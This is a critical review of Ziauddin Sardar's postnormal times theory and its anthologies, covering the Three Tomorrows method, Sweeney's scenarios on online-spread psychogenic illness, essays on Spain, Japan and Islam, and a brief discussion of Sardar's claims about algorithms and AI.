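The warning signs of creep are the four conditions from Sardar's 2015 essay: complexity, networks, contradictions and positive feedback. These signs rule out few systems, since Sardar and Sweeney also say that every national government is a complex, interconnected system close to a tipping point.

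Sardar and Sweeney divide creep into three phases, which are easiest to follow in a banking system. In phase one, the banks lend heavily to one another, but everything works. The authorities should simplify the system by cutting unnecessary connections and dealing with any black elephants, while avoiding hasty measures that could set off a crisis. In phase two, feedback begins as withdrawals from one bank frighten the customers of another. The authorities should find the sources of feedback and block them if possible, untangle connections, and identify the contradictions. Sardar and Sweeney also want them to "complexify", which seems to mean bringing more viewpoints into the analysis even as they simplify the system itself.

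In phase three, chaos takes over and "there is nothing we can really do", except perhaps continue resolving contradictions and reducing feedback as far as possible. Governments most need advice in this phase, but they get only that half-sentence. The claim that so little can be done is also too pessimistic. In March 1933, when depositors were emptying banks across the United States, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for several days. When the banks reopened, people brought much of their money back. The advice to resolve contradictions is also hard to reconcile with Sardar's claim in the introduction that people can only transcend them.

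Sardar and Sweeney say that a British government foresight unit has used the Menagerie in its work with stakeholders. They also admire a few experiments, such as giving legal rights to New Zealand's Whanganui River, but concede that "postnormal policy" has not yet emerged.

### Sweeney's case: tics, screens and wireless signals

"Infectious Connectivity" is the only paper in Sardar's anthology that fully demonstrates the method. In it, Sweeney considers how the web might affect people's minds and bodies. He begins with Le Roy, a small town in New York State, where a group of girls and one boy at the high school developed uncontrollable tics and spasms in 2011. At the peak, he says, 20 people had symptoms. The state health department diagnosed mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group without an infection or poison to cause them.

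Sweeney suspects that social media helped the symptoms spread. Some people blamed YouTube videos by a girl with severe tics who lived 250 miles away. A 36-year-old nurse in Le Roy also fell ill, although she had had no direct contact with the pupils. She had followed the news mainly on social media. Sweeney compares the outbreak with the dancing plague of 1518, when about 400 people in Strasbourg danced compulsively, some until they died. The historian John Waller attributes the dancing to misery and a belief in vengeful saints. Sweeney reasons that if culture shaped the symptoms in 1518, the web might do so now.

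He calls this "infectious connectivity", but he uses the term very loosely to cover the nurse's tics, the urge to check email and the desire to escape modern life altogether. These may have quite different causes.

Sweeney chooses small children's use of screens as his black elephant. In a survey by an online coupon site, 86 per cent of 2,403 parents said they had used a gadget to calm or occupy a child, while American paediatricians advised against screens for those under two. He also worries about One Laptop per Child, a charity that left tablets in two remote Ethiopian villages to see whether children could teach themselves to read. Sweeney found little sign that the charity had considered how the devices might affect them. But a black elephant is something experts widely predict, and Sweeney himself says the effects of screens are speculative and experts disagree about them.

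Sweeney's black swan is a terrorist group that uses ordinary websites and apps to attack people's nervous systems. He developed the idea from a 1970 book in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, later the US national security adviser, discussed impairing the brains of whole populations. Sweeney rejects a government attack as his black swan because it is too easy to imagine. But a danger he can name in advance is no longer a black swan in Taleb's sense, and anyone who tries to answer the method's questions about black swans faces the same problem.

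The black jellyfish is electromagnetic hypersensitivity. Some people report headaches, fatigue and burning sensations near wireless devices, and a few have moved to Green Bank, West Virginia, where the government restricts radio signals to protect telescopes. In double-blind trials, where neither the patient nor the researcher knows whether a signal is on, the symptoms don't match the exposure. The best predictor of symptoms is whether the person believes that a device is on. Sweeney asks what would happen if 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the world's population had these symptoms, and the fear spread as opposition to vaccines has.

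He turns these ideas into three linked scenarios:

- **Extended Present.** A language-learning app for young children becomes a worldwide success in 2018. Thousands of its users in 27 countries develop spasms or become almost catatonic, and angry parents riot.
- **Familiar Futures.** More than a decade later, leaked documents reveal that a government had paid for the technology behind such apps, as part of secret research into manipulating the brain. Hackers stole it in 2028. Soldiers who served in Africa now have strange neurological symptoms, and an extremist group there boasts of a new weapon.
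- **Unthought Futures.** Extremists threaten New York with an invisible weapon. Thousands of people develop headaches and nausea, and refuse to believe doctors who find nothing wrong. Online groups advise them to avoid electronics. Families leave the city, and the government ends up supporting rural camps where devices are banned.

The best thing in the chapter is that the third scenario works whether or not the weapon exists. Sweeney noticed that studies of the internet's future dealt mainly with access, services and infrastructure. By asking what might escalate, he moved from the effects of signals to the effects of believing in them, and then to practical questions about refugees and public health. A conventional forecast might well have missed these questions. The scenario is less clearly "unthought", since doctors have long known about mass psychogenic illness.

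Sweeney also leaves out much of the method. He doesn't sort the uncertainties and ignorance into their three kinds, say which phase of creep the web has reached or recommend a policy. The chapter first appeared in 2015, shortly before the journal paper, so some of these tools may not have been ready. Jordi Serra later gave more detailed guidance in an article on building scenarios with the Three Tomorrows, published in *Postnormal Matters* (Van Leemput, Hyökki and Jones, 2021).

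His evidence from Le Roy is thin. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* gives a slightly lower count, 18 adolescents and one young adult, and mentions only a hypothesis that intense media attention made the symptoms worse. The nurse could have picked up the same details from television or her neighbours. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* reports that people with symptoms did upload videos of themselves, so it is plausible that YouTube and Facebook played a role, but this doesn't show how large it was.

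Later events gave him more support. In June 2019 German neurologists began to see many patients whose tics closely resembled those of Jan Zimmermann, the star of a popular YouTube channel about Tourette's syndrome. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* describes nearly identical movements and the same unusual words and phrases. This is much stronger evidence than anything from Le Roy, because strangers are unlikely to invent the same phrases independently. Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022), in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*, examined 32 patients with this illness in 2021. Complex movements and vocalisations outnumbered simple ones by nine to one, unlike in ordinary tics. During the pandemic clinicians in many countries also reported a marked rise in teenagers with sudden tic-like behaviour, although isolation and anxiety may explain part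 of it.

So Sweeney was right that such symptoms could spread online, and his first scenario has roughly the right date. But the credit belongs mainly to the sociologist Robert Bartholomew, who had already warned that social media might cause "a far greater or global episode". Sweeney quotes this warning before he applies the method. The details he added himself, such as secret brain research and stolen weapons, have no comparable support.

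The evidence for the hypersensitivity scenario is mixed. The blind trials support his view that belief matters, but nothing in the chapter suggests that a tenth of humanity might develop the symptoms. Fear of wireless signals can spread quickly, as it did in Britain in 2020, when people set fire to phone masts because they thought 5G was connected with Covid-19. But the arsonists were angry or frightened rather than ill.

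### Definitions that change between essays

The book gives no consistent lengths for the three tomorrows. The Extended Present covers five to ten years in the paper by Sardar and Sweeney, but ten to fifteen in "Infectious Connectivity" and in Sardar's "Postnormal Times Revisited". An event twelve years away could therefore belong to either of the first two tomorrows. Sardar and Sweeney call the dates elastic, but users who disagree about where one tomorrow ends and the next begins will start with different questions and look for different animals.

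Sardar and Sweeney use "unknown unknowns", the phrase Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defence secretary, for both the black swans of Familiar Futures and the invincible ignorance of Unthought Futures. They call black jellyfish "unknown knowns", meaning things that people wrongly think they understand.

The classification of ignorance itself changes from essay to essay.

| Essay | Three kinds of ignorance |
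|---|---|
| "Welcome to Postnormal Times" (2010), where Sardar calls them "ignorance-cubed" | Ignorance of one's own ignorance; ignorance of the risks built into recent developments; ignorance caused by too much information |
| "Postnormal Times Revisited" (2015) | Ignorance of the world's complexity and of other cultures; questions that only the future can answer; the "Unthought", which people cannot or will not consider |
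| "The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times" (2016) | Plain, vincible and invincible |

Information overload drops out after 2010, although it has hardly become less of a problem. The classification of risks from new inventions is more confusing. In 2016 Sardar and Sweeney use genetically modified food as an example of vincible ignorance, but they define invincible ignorance with a quotation from the 2010 essay that includes "the potential risks of recent developments". A regulator deciding on a new crop could therefore class ignorance of its risks as either kind. If the ignorance is vincible, the sensible course is to monitor the crop and wait for evidence, but if it is invincible, Sardar and Sweeney would have the regulator rethink an entire worldview.

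## How the concepts were applied, taught and revised

Apart from "Infectious Connectivity", the applications in Sardar's anthology rely mainly on complexity, chaos and contradictions. Essays by Serra, Jordan and Sardar show how much these three ideas can explain on their own.

### Spain, Japan and Islam

In "Postnormal Governance", Serra argues that governments still expect acting on A to produce the result they want on B, although such actions now set off reactions "all the way to Z". His most detailed case is his own country, Spain. After house prices collapsed, unemployment peaked at 27.2 per cent in early 2013, and by 2015 more than 100,000 families had lost their homes. If the sale of a home didn't cover the loan, the family still owed the bank the difference. The conservative government refused to change this rule. Its interior minister awarded a police medal to the Virgin Mary, and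 the government moved some protest offences from the courts to administrators.

Mortgage law and falling prices explain the evictions without postnormal theory. Serra could have used the idea of positive feedback, since evictions put more homes on the market, which lowers prices and leaves the next family with a larger debt, but he doesn't. He uses "chaos" mainly to warn that a rally in Catalonia or a school boycott could have enormous consequences. He was right to take Catalonia seriously. Its government held an independence referendum in October 2017, and Madrid responded by imposing direct rule. He also thought Spain's fragile government was bound to fall, and it did in June 2018. A good political journalist could have made both forecasts without the three Cs.

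Some of Serra's other evidence counts against him. Russia set out to take Crimea and had it within weeks, a very direct link between action and result, whatever followed later. Feedback helps to explain how Egypt's protests, organised on Facebook, grew so fast, but not why the army ended up in power, which had more to do with its weapons and organisation.

Serra relies more on the concepts when he gives advice. He uses Ashby's law to argue that state institutions need diversity, and positive feedback to argue that officials should consider a policy's side effects before they adopt it. He adds that most administrations see public participation as a nuisance and confine it to a few channels, and that they should open many more.

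Jordan's "Postnormal Japan" contains the clearest illustration of the three Cs in Sardar's book, a Rubik's Cube whose rules keep changing. The ordinary cube is simple, because anyone can learn the pattern that solves it. To represent complexity, Jordan makes the player colour-blind and has every turn trigger another, random turn. For chaos, he lets the squares communicate, so that each turn also changes the colour of a random square on every side. Eventually the cube may have ten red squares, although a side has room for only nine. This contradiction makes the puzzle impossible to solve. The player would have to choose a different aim, which helps to explain Sardar's claim that people can only transcend contradictions.

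Jordan thinks Japan is better prepared for postnormal times than most countries because it has been combining foreign and local ideas since it opened to the West in 1854. His best example of a contradiction is from the Second World War, when the army regarded the Soviet Union as the main enemy, the navy chose the United States, and Japan eventually surrendered to both. This is a poor model for handling contradictions, and Jordan's reasons for admiring modern Japan are also weak. He praises its parliament, its awareness of the outside world and its long-term planning. He says that reforms in the 1990s corrected the dominance of the Liberal Democratic Party, but the party was out of government for only about four years between 1955 and the publication of the Reader. He doesn't mention the ageing population, which any long-term plan for Japan would have to address. He also calls the country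 a republic, although the emperor is central to his story.

The essay also poses a problem for the theory. If Japan was already complex, chaotic and contradictory in the nineteenth century, these conditions don't depend on the internet or cheap air travel, and the present is less unusual than Sardar believes.

"Islamic Futures in Postnormal Times" is the most ambitious of the three essays. Sardar argues that if Muslims want better futures, they must give up the belief that there is one true Islam, which they should impose on everyone, and the belief that sharia is divine and unchangeable. He regards sharia as the work of fallible jurists who interpreted sacred texts for their own societies.

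Sardar's best argument is about decline. Many Muslims believe that the community of the Prophet and the first caliphs was perfect. If so, later generations can only move away from perfection. He replies with examples of Muslims who planned ahead. The caliph Umar refused to divide conquered lands among his soldiers because later generations would need them, and Muslim cities protected nearby woodland and watercourses from development.

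Sardar also recommends "backcasting", in which planners start from a future they want and work backwards. He imagines Karachi in 2040 with jobs, clean water and good public transport. He asks what must be in place by 2038 for this to happen, then by 2036, and so on back to the present, where he has a list of first steps.

Hardly any of this depends on postnormal theory. Sardar's notes show that he took the Karachi example from an article he published in 2006, four years before "Welcome to Postnormal Times". He uses only one of the Three Tomorrows, the Extended Present, and gives it yet another length, "up to five years". Backcasting also fits badly with his view that people cannot control events, because it requires a timetable of milestones decades ahead. He does say planners should keep revising the timetable and allow for surprises.

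Complexity does support one step in Sardar's argument. He says that Muslim societies need plurality because a society with a single official interpretation of Islam cannot cope with complicated and varied problems. This will probably persuade readers who already value pluralism, but someone who believes that sharia is God's law can answer that God would have foreseen complexity. Sardar offers such a reader more when he cites the Prophet's own conduct, such as the amnesty for his enemies in Mecca and the constitution of Medina, which included Jews and polytheists.

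### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

The Reader has no essay on AI, but Sardar discusses it briefly in several places. In the introduction he cites a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees that AI could wipe out many manual and office jobs and increase inequality. His boldest claim is that in postnormal times people will build whatever is technically possible, whether or not it is necessary, legitimate or ethical. He expects AI and big data to make it easier to profile communities, and fears autonomous weapons that select targets by race or behaviour. He thinks regulators and ethics committees provide "no real checks".

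Governments have sometimes stopped a feasible technology. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. Sardar gives a milder counterexample in his essay on Islam, noting that air travel has become slower since airlines retired Concorde. His claim is more plausible for software, which a small group can copy and adapt without anyone's permission.

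In "Postnormal Times Revisited" Sardar describes the physicists and mathematicians who write trading algorithms as a new elite whose skills let them escape public oversight. He expected algorithms to spread into recruitment, student assessment, benefits and health care. This was a good forecast. In 2020, after the British government cancelled school exams, the regulator in England used an algorithm to set grades. It lowered about 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had recommended for school leavers, and the government abandoned it within days. Sardar also expected more "flash crashes" as algorithms spread, but the grading failure was of a different kind, because it came from a bad rule that ministers could reverse once pupils protested.

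Sardar's discussion of predictive policing is less reliable. He describes how London's Metropolitan Police sent officers to areas marked on daily maps, which a computer produced from local crime patterns and theories about how wild animals forage. He compares this with the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, but the maps predicted only where crimes might happen. He also says that scientists can tell a criminal's brain scan from a normal one, but they cannot do this reliably for an individual.

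Two of Sardar's cases of dangerous "predictive analytics" don't involve prediction. In one, a university contacted the police, who arrested a British student while he was researching terrorism. In the other, a former employer contacted the police, who visited a New York writer over searches for pressure cookers and backpacks. Sardar overlooks a better argument from his own theory. If police patrol an area more heavily, they may record more crime there, and the computer may then send them back. This positive feedback could make a biased map look accurate.

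Sardar says much more about AI in "The Smog of Ignorance", which he wrote before ChatGPT appeared. The paper is in the second volume of the Reader. He starts from a familiar pyramid in which people turn data into information, information into knowledge, and knowledge into wisdom. He says that in postnormal times big data replaces data at the bottom, "trigoxic" knowledge replaces ordinary knowledge, and AI replaces wisdom at the top. Trigoxic knowledge is a mixture of true knowledge, toxic knowledge and invincible ignorance.

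The definition changes within the same volume. In their introduction, Sardar and his co-editor Shamim Miah list the three ingredients as plain, vincible and invincible ignorance, so true knowledge is no longer one of them. "Toxic knowledge" is also confusing because it covers both false beliefs and knowledge that people use to do harm. Correcting mistakes may help with fake news but will do nothing about autonomous weapons, which are dangerous because the science behind them works.

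Sardar also changes his mind about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was tweeting "Heil Hitler", and Microsoft shut it down the same day. The introduction to the Reader uses Tay to show how users can turn a technology to new purposes, while "The Smog of Ignorance" uses it to show that AI contains the prejudices of its makers. The first explanation is better, because Twitter users had deliberately taught Tay to produce abuse. Sardar's example of Google's photo app, which labelled black people as gorillas, illustrates bias better.

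Sardar's main conclusion is that AI cannot be wise. Part of his evidence is a 2018 workshop where researchers wrote summaries of imaginary scientific papers from up to fifty years in the future. They decided that none of the technologies they had invented was wise, and reported a "gut feeling" that wisdom belongs mainly to humans. This is evidence of the participants' opinions, but it doesn't show what machines can do. Sardar also points out that psychologists measure wisdom by asking people to judge it, and infers that only humans can be wise. That doesn't follow, because people can also judge qualities in non-humans, such as which horse is fastest in a race.

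Sardar takes a stronger argument from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who says that only humans can take responsibility for a decision. This is a good reason to make a particular person answerable when a hospital or court uses AI, even if the AI gives excellent advice. More recent AI has weakened Sardar's claim that AI could never acquire tacit knowledge. One of his examples is the ability to speak Urdu, which he says people can acquire only by joining a community, but AI systems now hold conversations in Urdu after learning from texts and recordings.

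By 2024, Sardar and colleagues were treating ChatGPT as a "distinctively postnormal phenomenon". In the introduction to the second volume, Sardar and Miah worry about its effects on education and journalism. They repeat the criticism that such programs produce "fluent bullshit", and warn that machine superintelligence might threaten human survival. These dangers are quite different, because a chatbot that talks nonsense is a risk to people who trust it, while a superintelligent machine would be dangerous because of its competence. AI has improved so much since then that the second danger now deserves more than the passing mention they give it.

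In the opening pages of *An Introduction to Postnormal Times Theory*, Mayo (2026) lists artificial intelligence and killer robots among a series of modern anxieties. He also mentions the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI has hacked the "operating system" of civilisation, but doesn't assess it there. The table of contents has a heading for technology but none for AI.

### From anthology to textbook

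The Reader became a core text for Sardar's circle. It is on the Centre's reading list, and Jordan abridged it in 2020. In *Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times* (2019), Sardar, Serra and Jordan applied the theory to trends, emerging issues and scenarios in the Muslim world. *World Futures Review* published a special issue on postnormal times in 2021. Serra's 2021 article on scenarios cites the Reader for the concept of the black jellyfish.

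The second volume, which Sardar and colleagues published in 2024, has 24 essays and an introduction. It depends less on Sardar, who wrote four of its essays alone, compared with six of the nineteen in the first volume. Montuori also discusses what might lie beyond postnormal times.

Much of the new material is about Covid-19. Christopher Burr Jones, Serra and Mayo call the pandemic "the perfect postnormal storm" because speed, scope, scale and simultaneity combined with the three Cs. Sardar and Miah say events such as this have "stress tested" the methodology. The pandemic fits the theory well, but recognising the fit afterwards is a fairly easy test. A harder test would compare officials who used the Three Tomorrows before 2020 with officials who planned in some other way.

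More of the contributors to the second volume come from outside the Centre. Michael Anderson writes about drama teaching, and Olga Van Oost, of a Flemish heritage institute, asks what museums should become now that Black Lives Matter has made them contested places. Philip Spies and Chris Jones apply the theory to the pandemic in South Africa, in an essay they first published in Afrikaans. In Queensland, the Sunshine Coast's council and university used polylogues in a research project on how to involve residents in local problems. Because the editors chose these essays, readers can learn from them where the ideas have spread but little about what sceptics think.

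Some of these writers owe more to Funtowicz and Ravetz than to Sardar. Kjellrun Hiis Hauge and Richard Barwell want mathematics lessons to show pupils how values and uncertainty enter mathematical models, so that they can later take part in extended peer communities. Their proposal clearly uses the 1993 paper, and it would make sense even if the present were not a special period of history. The same is true of an earlier case that Sardar describes in the first volume, in which the Chicago artist Frances Whitehead drew on post-normal science when she involved local people in the slow clean-up of polluted land for a new park and trail.

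### Changes to the theory and method

Most of the vocabulary has survived, but its users have rearranged parts of it.

| Element | In the first Reader | In later texts |
|---|---|---|
| Three Cs and four Ss | Forces behind postnormal times, and features of change | Mayo keeps both lists |
| Ignorance | Three different classifications | Mayo keeps the plain, vincible and invincible kinds |
| Stages of change | Creep, lag and burst | Mayo adds "tilt", which he places between creep and burst |
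| Menagerie | Each animal belongs to one tomorrow | Serra uses all three animals to check earlier scenarios |
| Three Tomorrows | A method with time spans and questions | Serra calls it an approach and adds a three-stage process |
| Normality | Whatever is frequent and dominant | Serra calls the idea itself "toxic" |
| What comes next | A new normal, reached through imagination and polylogue | Sardar proposes the "transnormal" |

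Serra made the most useful changes. In his article on scenarios, which Sardar and colleagues reprint, he divides the work on each tomorrow into three stages. Users identify the main issues, answer a set of questions and then build their scenarios.

Suppose a pensions ministry has written several scenarios for 2050, and all of them assume that most people will earn wages until they retire. To explore Unthought Futures, the ministry would first ask whether a bias or assumption is limiting its view. It would then ask whether its trends and earlier scenarios still make sense, and which possibilities it has left out. Once it noticed the assumption about wages, it would write a scenario in which that assumption fails, and look for black elephants, black swans and black jellyfish that it had missed.

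Serra suggests that users look for hidden assumptions with causal layered analysis, the futurist Sohail Inayatullah's technique for examining successively deeper reasons for people's views. He admits that such critical techniques are often better at exposing assumptions than at building scenarios. To build scenarios, he recommends more conventional tools, such as morphological analysis, in which planners combine different possible values of the main variables.

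This solves two problems in the version by Sardar and Sweeney. Users no longer have to reserve the black jellyfish for the distant future, so it doesn't matter that jellyfish have already shut down power stations. They also reach the third tomorrow by questioning what they think they know, so the number of years matters less. Serra says that a later tomorrow doesn't refute an earlier one, so a ministry can keep its ordinary forecast alongside the stranger scenario.

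Serra's questions are still too easy to answer. One asks whether "our worldview somehow limits our future perspective", and the answer is always yes. He gives no rule for deciding which assumptions deserve a scenario or when to stop looking for more. He also lists the superiority of science over other forms of knowledge among the assumptions people fail to question but, like Sardar with his polylogue, offers no way to deal with false claims.

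Sardar's own additions are mostly about how postnormal times might end. Sardar and colleagues describe the "transnormal" as a condition beyond capitalism, modernity and postmodernism, in which Western knowledge no longer dominates. To get there, he proposes "mutually assured diversity", which means that every culture has the right to understand and represent itself in its own terms. The idea has twelve dimensions, including dissent, democracy, dignity and degrowth, and all twelve begin with the letter D. (Cole, who made fun of the three Cs in 2011, could hardly have asked for more.)

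The transnormal at least gives the theory a clearer goal than the first volume did. But the twelve dimensions can conflict. If Indians choose the modernisation that Kapoor wanted, they exercise the right that Sardar gives every culture, but they may also reject degrowth. Sardar would have to say which principle matters more.

Mayo is more cheerful about progress than Sardar was in 2010. He writes that everything is "at the same time better and worse than ever before", and cites medical advances and wider access to education as reasons for hope. This is a sensible correction to Sardar's view that progress is obsolete, but it makes the period harder to define, since most periods have been better in some ways and worse in others.

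Mayo opens with a comparison meant to show how much has changed. On 18 April 1930 a BBC announcer told listeners there was no news, and the station played piano music instead. On the same date in 2024, within a few hours, the United States vetoed full UN membership for Palestine, Germany arrested two alleged Russian agents and Kenya went into mourning after an air crash. But on 18 April 1930 rebels in Bengal raided the British armouries at Chittagong, and a church fire in Romania killed more than a hundred people. The comparison is good evidence that news travels faster now, but not that more is happening.
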